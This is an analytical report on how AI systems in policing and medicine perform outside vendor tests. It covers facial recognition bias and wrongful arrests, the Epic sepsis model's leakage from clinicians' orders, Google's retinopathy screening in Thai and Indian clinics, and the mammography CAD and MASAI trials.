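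The main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer reviews the match, and police must look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It had therefore had no chance to examine the safeguards with the bias in mind.

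The Home Office's software was also old. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and was on version 5.9 by December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias, and NIST's records give this some support. Between algorithms the company submitted in 2018 and 2024, the false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. A police force in New South Wales used a Cognitec algorithm from 2011 until 2025 without updating it. A vendor's latest benchmark score may therefore be for a newer version than the one a buyer has.

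Britain has chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national face-matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it too, according to the Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025). The ministry says police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation", and in December 2025 it planned operational trials for early 2026. That statement does not rule out the use of other settings, so the old problem could return. Cognitec's software also had settings with no false positives for any group, but the police moved away from a stricter threshold because it gave them too few names.

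### How police came to jail Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a search service with billions of pictures taken from the internet. It returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee, as a possible suspect.

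West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the bank's surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief admitted the mistake in March 2026, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He pointed out that someone who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person in its photograph. West Fargo police never sought charges against Lipps, because they did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

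A Fargo detective reportedly wrote in court documents that Lipps resembled the suspect in her facial features, build and hairstyle. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and police in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July. She spent more than three months in jail there before she was transferred to North Dakota, where her lawyer found bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December and she left jail the next day.

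The search does not account for all of that time. Lipps says in her own complaint that Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She is suing the city and the detective for $10 million, alleging that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage, that the detective did not investigate properly and that the department failed to train its officers. No court has ruled on these allegations. The city declined to comment on the suit, and one of her lawyers says the authorities have never formally cleared her, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026).

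It is unclear whether the software made a mistake, because the photograph it received came from a fake card and may or may not have shown Lipps. If it did, Clearview identified the right face, but the police still needed to find out who had used the card. If it showed somebody else, the software returned a lookalike, as any system searching billions of pictures sometimes will. At the rate the laboratory measured for Corsight's live software, one wrong match per 100 million comparisons, searching a billion photographs would produce about ten wrong matches.

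In either case, the arrest depended on people treating a lead as an identification. The chief said of the result, "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect," according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. The department has since stopped using West Fargo's system, and a commander must now approve each search.

Comparing the pictures by eye is a weaker check than it seems, because the software has already picked the people who look most like the suspect from millions or billions of faces. An innocent candidate will therefore often look convincing. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports the same criticism of the police in the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail in Maryland. Evidence that does not depend on appearance,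 such as Lipps's bank records, is a much better test.

### What American judges have decided

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Alain Vizcay Osorio had gone to jail on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face search, and prosecutors dropped the case when he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge found good reason to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

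The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit continue but does not find the detective liable, and he denies wrongdoing. Osorio alleges in the complaint that department policy allowed officers to treat face matches only as leads, which suggests that a written rule alone is not enough.

In 2025, by contrast, another federal judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit against the Detroit police officer who had prepared the warrant for her arrest. Police had arrested her when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of a face search, and held her for 10 hours. The judge called this troubling but ruled that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). A mistaken arrest can therefore be lawful if the officer had probable cause at the time.

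### Why nobody knows the rate of wrongful arrests

The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents some of the people arrested, knew of 15 wrongful arrests in June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March. The groups may apply different criteria, and both numbers are minimums. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (September 2026) described the wrongful arrest of a man in Jacksonville, who may be among the 15.

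Such a count can't be turned into an error rate without the number of arrests that followed face searches, which no national record tracks. Police in Miami ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to a summary of a Washington Post investigation in the AI Incident Database. A researcher would have to check each of the other 136 arrests to learn whether it was a mistake, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons and some cases may still have been open.

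The number of mistakes is just as hard to establish. Fewer than 7% of the Miami defendants learned that police had used the technology. In Cleveland, police applied to search a murder suspect's home without telling the judge that they had relied on a face search, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The software had returned several people as possible matches. Defendants who don't know about a search cannot challenge it, and if they plead guilty or prosecutors drop the charges, nobody may link the arrest to the software. The fifteen known cases could be rare errors among many sound arrests, or a small fraction of the mistakes that have occurred.

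## The Epic sepsis model

A team at the University of Michigan tested Epic Systems' sepsis prediction model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using. They could count the patients the model missed because hospitals keep records of who developed sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about which patients had sepsis and when it began, and part from the model's use of doctors' decisions as evidence.

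### A new score every 20 minutes

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can make organs fail. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the government institute that supported the Michigan research. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Common signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in less dangerous conditions. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," says Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each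 hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. An alert therefore helps most if it arrives before a doctor suspects sepsis.

Epic sells electronic health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its sepsis model runs inside that software. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the first version as a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of patient information by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. One of the inputs is whether the patient is on antibiotics.

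At Michigan, the software updated each patient's score every 20 minutes. The hospital set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

### Two in three cases missed

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published their external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, with sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). ACDIS's *Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says* gives the number of hospitalisations with an alert, 6,971, and the number of missed cases, 1,709. The other counts follow from these:

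| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of patients without it. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

Most of the sepsis patients the model caught also received prompt treatment. According to Healthcare Innovation, only 183 of these 843 patients had not received antibiotics before sepsis set in or within three hours afterwards. An alert could have made the most difference for those 183, who make up 7% of all the sepsis cases. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% still got antibiotics in time, which leaves about 684 with neither an alert nor timely treatment. The model therefore flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly and 21%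 of those they did not, whereas an early warning system should flag a larger share of the second group.

At a positive predictive value of 12%, staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives a higher figure, 15, for a system that alerts only once per patient. If staff re-examined patients after every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 examinations per case.

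### Which patients had sepsis, and since when

Epic trained its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, so the codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis. One critic told MedCity News (2021) that the model was essentially trained to identify the patients who would be billed for sepsis.

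The Michigan researchers used a different reference standard. They counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as well as patients with a diagnosis code for sepsis whose records showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of each other. Diagnosis codes therefore played some part in both Epic's definition and theirs. Dutta and colleagues summarise an outside study that relied on diagnosis codes and measured an AUC of 0.83 for the same model. That is at the top of Epic's range, which suggests that Epic calculated its figure correctly for its own definition.

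Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis starts. Epic dated the onset from the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh says the company had in effect built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

The prediction can then rely on orders that doctors placed because they already suspected sepsis. The scores in the following timeline are invented, but the 55 minutes between the antibiotic order and the onset of sepsis is the median that Kamran and colleagues found.

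| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | A patient arrives with a cough and a slight fever | 3 |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 10:20 | The software recalculates with the antibiotics in the record and raises an alert | 8 |
| 10:55 | The patient's signs and test results meet the definition of sepsis | 8 |

The doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00, 20 minutes before the alert appears, and so learns nothing from it. A researcher who accepts every score up to 10:55 still records a correct warning, 35 minutes early, while one who accepts scores only up to 10:00 records a miss.

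According to the University of Michigan, the 2021 study removed scores for patients whom the model flagged after a clinician had intervened. Kamran and colleagues, who include Singh, instead say it used predictions made before sepsis onset. By their description, the 10:20 alert would still count as a success, so even the AUC of 0.63 may overstate the model's performance.

### Accuracy before any test or treatment

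Kamran and colleagues tested for this leak by evaluating the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They compared three cut-off times for the model's predictions. The strictest excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how severe an infection is. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

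| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The positive predictive value of 5% was about the same as the base rate, so a hospital would have found about as many cases by picking the same number of patients at random.

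The patients and the definition of sepsis were the same in every row. Changing the cut-off from discharge to the onset of sepsis lowered the AUC by 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. Epic's own test may not have included scores from so late in a stay, but timing could explain much of the dispute even if everyone had agreed on which patients had sepsis.

The Epic model's AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because of leakage and partly because the record contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop may come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early, and the rest from its reliance on what doctors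 had done.

The strictest test may also slightly understate the Epic model's accuracy. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and patients with sepsis typically met the definition about five hours after admission. A patient without sepsis who received none of the four orders could accumulate scores for days, with more chances of a high one. That might explain a result slightly below 0.5, but the Epic model is still unlikely to have given a useful early warning, since the simple model did almost as badly.

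### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It argued that Michigan had used a low threshold, which would likely produce more false alarms, and that the study ignored the analysis and fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model. But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Epic's point about fine-tuning is fairer, but it also means that hospitals could not rely on the developer's figure without testing the model themselves.

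The company also said that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in mortality among sepsis patients, and research in Colorado that found the model more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score. Neither finding contradicts the Michigan results, because a model can be more accurate than a poor alternative and still miss most cases, and alerts may help by making staff more attentive even if they are often wrong.

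The evidence on whether the model improves patients' health is mixed. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified patients by billing codes, and because staff who look harder for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which by itself lowers the death rate. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients got antibiotics no sooner with the model.

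Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. That difference could plausibly explain how both figures are correct, but they are not equally useful, because a hospital buys an early warning system to find patients whose sepsis its doctors have not yet recognised.

Michigan may also have been a difficult place to test the model, which did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But Michigan's result was not unusual. Northwell Health, a hospital group, reviewed the external validations of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025 and calculated a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reports.

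### The second version

According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new model combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 66 items from the patient's record and produces a score every 15 minutes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients.

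The company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Its computerised form requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected if the patient had a culture and antibiotics. Epic's spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist" when the company developed its first model. The model's training data came from 2013 to 2015, but the definition was published in 2016, two years before Epic released the model.

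A 2025 independent validation in a Cleveland hospital's emergency department measured an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one. Three more studies followed in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model at four health systems, including Michigan, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues used the standard version, without local training, at three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

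| Study | Hospital visits | Trained locally | AUC | Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Epic gave Wong and colleagues AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and Dutta and colleagues quote Epic figures of 0.84 to 0.88. This time, outside testing supported the developer's figures. Two likely reasons are that the model was trained locally and that the outside researchers used Epic's definition of sepsis.

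The definition of sepsis still affects the measured performance. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three definitions and obtained an AUC of 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the rules that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance criteria. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

The leak also appears much smaller. When Wong and colleagues ended their evaluation at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The live alerts may have made this result look better by prompting some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched models.

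Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from staff. They also report no significant loss of accuracy before treatment, but their test was weak for Sepsis-3. They had dated onset by the culture or antibiotics, so cutting off the scores at the same orders removed very little. When they cut off the scores at the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The share of patients with sepsis may have been higher in that comparison, so the drop is not necessarily due to leakage.

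None of these studies can include patients whose sepsis everyone missed, because the computerised definition of Sepsis-3 requires that a patient received antibiotics.

### Accuracy per patient and per alert

The AUCs are high partly because many of the patients were easy to tell apart. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from that department, the AUC was 0.75.

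Wong and colleagues also left some of the hardest cases out of the calculation. On Epic's advice, they discarded scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count was not yet available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the sepsis definition before they had a usable score. Michigan had the highest share, and counting its excluded patients as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

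The AUCs in the table also treat a whole hospital stay as one prediction, whereas staff receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a conventional AUC of 0.86 by taking each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the entire stay for patients who never developed it. When they instead went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62. The positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

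The model did better at other hospitals on similar measures. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for predictions of sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 within 12 hours. The model wasn't trained locally at the Boston hospitals, which may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also left out the first two hours and averaged separate results for each hour of the stay. Despite the better results elsewhere, Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours.

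Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting any that follow a patient's first. Wong and colleagues recommend this but warn that it does not make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms muted later warnings that would have come just before patients developed sepsis. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions should therefore test the muting rule along with the model.

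By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues found the second version more accurate at every site, so organisations using the first have a good reason to switch. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the second version saves lives.

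## AI that reads eye scans and mammograms

Epic's sepsis model calculates scores from information that hospital staff have already recorded. Software that reads medical images needs someone to take a usable picture, and the patient must then reach a doctor who can act on the result. Google's detector of diabetic eye disease was very accurate on stored photographs, but nurses in Thai clinics struggled to use it. American clinics had already adopted software for finding breast cancer when large studies showed that it did little good. Both fields now have better evidence from routine care.

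### Google's results on stored photographs

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of preventable blindness, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to find those who need treatment.

Google trained its system on more than 130,000 retinal photographs. In 2016 the company published results on stored pictures from 4,997 American patients. At one threshold, the system had 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer. At a lower threshold, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 93.4%. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test on 25,326 stored pictures from Thailand's national screening programme, in which the system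 caught 97% of cases and the programme's human graders caught 74%.

The Thai test used only gradable pictures, meaning those clear enough to judge. A restriction like this can exclude many patients. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt to reproduce Google's 2016 results, cites an estimate that 75% of the pictures in one public collection of retinal photographs were gradable. The rest were out of focus, too dark or too bright.

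### The system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues spent eight months observing and interviewing nurses at 11 Thai clinics that tried the system. Most of the researchers worked for Google.

Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an eye doctor, often in batches covering several weeks. Results typically took another week or two. The software could in principle produce a result within 10 minutes.

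In practice, Google's system refused to grade more than a fifth of the pictures, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study. Google had designed it to reject pictures below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or with dark areas.

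Patients whose pictures the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or with little time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures, and resented sending away patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the possible cost and travel.

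Slow internet connections added to the delays because the clinics had to upload every picture for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 in the first two hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers responded by having eye specialists review pictures the system had refused, alongside the patient's medical records, before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients a journey but made them depend again on a scarce specialist. The system worked well for some staff. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

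### How accuracy can hold while screening falls short

The system was still accurate on live patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports its use on 7,651 people at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. It had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists who read the same images had 84.8% sensitivity and nearly the same specificity.

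Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy, apparently this one. If so, the high accuracy and the nurses' frustration come from the same deployment. The system rejected between 8% and 39% of pictures in the accuracy study, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026). The range probably reflects differences between clinics.

A simple formula shows how much refused pictures can matter. Let r be the share of people with the disease whose pictures the system refuses, s its sensitivity on the pictures it accepts, and f the share of refused patients who go on to see a specialist. If the specialist recognises every case, then:

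share of cases that the service finds = (1 − r) × s + r × f

Suppose the system rejects 21% of pictures and has 97% sensitivity on the rest. If every patient with a rejected picture sees a specialist, the service finds 98% of cases. If half of them do, it finds 87%, and if none do, 77%. The developer can correctly report 97% sensitivity in all three situations. The real share of cases found will be lower, because some patients the system correctly flags will also miss their appointments.

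The quality cut-off is in effect a second threshold. A stricter cut-off improves accuracy on the remaining pictures by excluding difficult pictures, but it sends more people elsewhere. The right setting depends on how easily patients can reach a specialist. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) criticize the Thai study for not showing that more patients followed up on their referrals, and note that the health system might lack the specialists to treat them.

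### After 600,000 patients in India

Clinics in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu have used Google's system on more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Many of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, so this is largely the developer's own evaluation, but American eye doctors supplied the reference standard.

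| Study | Pictures | What counted as a case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Stored, United States | Disease serious enough to refer | 90.3% or 97.5% | 98.1% or 93.4% |
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2019 | Stored, Thailand | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022 | Live screening, Thailand | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
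| Brant and colleagues, 2025 | Routine screening, India | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The rows use different definitions, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the accuracy Google reported in 2016 broadly held up in routine use. In India, the system did not clear anyone with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. It rated four such patients as moderate, which was enough for a referral. However, the researchers kept only pictures on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

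The system rejected 20.9% of the Indian pictures, about the same share as in Thailand, while the human graders found 13.1% ungradable. Among people over 60 it rejected 32.5%, perhaps because cataracts and small pupils are more common at that age. It probably also rejected the pictures of about a dozen patients with severe or proliferative disease. The graders found 146 such cases, but the reported sensitivity of 97.0% with four misses implies a total of only about 133.

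Those patients received a referral too, which is why Brant and colleagues give a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. A referral protects sight only if the patient keeps the appointment, and the study did not report how many did. By October 2024 Google was licensing the system to partners in India and Thailand for wider use, according to HIT Consultant (2024).

### Software that accepts unreadable pictures

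In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) independently tested eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. They had invited 25 manufacturers, including Google, whose system was not among the eight tested. The researchers suggest that some companies may have declined for fear of poor results, though nothing shows that this was Google's reason.

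All eight systems detected at least 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy cases. Sensitivity for all disease that needed a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. False alarms varied much more. The most sensitive system, from NEC, flagged 61.4% of people with no retinopathy, while MONA.health's system flagged 4.3% but detected only 84.2% of the cases needing referral.

The study also found the opposite fault from the one in Thailand. Human graders could not grade the pictures from about 5,600 visits, which in England means a person must take another look. When the researchers counted these visits as cases to catch, every system's sensitivity fell, MONA's from 84.2% to 75.2%. The published counts imply that MONA's software returned a negative result for roughly 3,600 of the 5,600. If a screening service sent only flagged pictures to human graders, most of those patients would wrongly be told their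 eyes were fine.

Less than 3% of the English visits were ungradable. English clinics widen every patient's pupils with drops before taking photographs, whereas the Indian clinics did so only after other attempts had failed. Eye drops may therefore prevent more lost patients than a better algorithm would, though they take time and staff.

Some other systems have done much worse outside the conditions they were built for. A Singaporean research institute developed one, which Zeiss sells, on hospital pictures of eyes with widened pupils. When field workers in India used it for house-to-house screening, with handheld cameras and no eye drops to widen the pupils, it identified only 62.7% of eyes with disease needing referral, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. In a test of seven algorithms on pictures from almost 24,000 American veterans, sensitivity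 ranged from 51% to 86%, Retinal Physician reports.

Screening software can also help by saving patients a separate appointment. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening at their regular clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. The outcome favours the AI group almost by design because they were examined on the spot, but that convenience is also the software's practical advantage.

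### Computer-aided detection of breast cancer

American clinics adopted software to help read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, long before modern AI. The software, called computer-aided detection, marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again. The FDA first approved it in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was paying for it. By 2008 clinics used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

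Tests on stored mammograms gave some reason for optimism. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 stored cases with and without the software. The cases included mammograms from 31 women who had screened negative but later developed cancer. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these mammograms with the software, up from 32.2% without it. They also would have recalled more healthy women for further tests, with the rate rising from 16.9% to 23.9%.

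That trade looks much worse in real screening, where cancer is rare. In the stored set, the software led to about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. If the same changes applied to 2,000 women, ten of whom had cancer, the software would help find about one extra cancer and cause about 140 extra false recalls. The software also marked at least one spot in 82% of the cancer-free cases, and radiologists had to dismiss those marks.

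Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined results from ordinary American clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists' overall accuracy, measured by the AUC, was lower with the software. A further study in 2011 found that the software increased recalls without improving sensitivity, and that the invasive tumours found with it were no smaller or less advanced. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms that American radiologists had read with and without the software and again found no improvement in accuracy.

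These studies were observational, so the clinics or radiologists that used the software may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Supporters could also argue that the technology would improve. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that its benefits were disputed, but expected it to become increasingly important. Even so, insurers had been paying for years for software that large studies did not find beneficial.

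### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a newer system in Swedish screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

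Earlier results showed that AI-supported mammography screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a negative screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. A high number of them can mean that radiologists are missing tumours.

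| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports the trial's formal conclusion that AI-supported screening was non-inferior on interval cancers, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, instead highlighted a 12% reduction, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*. The arithmetic is right, but the rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11, so the trial is much stronger evidence of non-inferiority than of a 12% reduction.

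The higher sensitivity is better established, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Going by the published rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The AI group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging. Longer follow-up could show how much of the extra detection was useful.

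### What stored images cannot show

When researchers test software on stored mammograms, they may have to count a flagged spot as a false alarm if no doctor investigated it at the time, even if it was a tumour. In the MASAI trial, radiologists could recall the woman to check the spot. Follow-up then identified many of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

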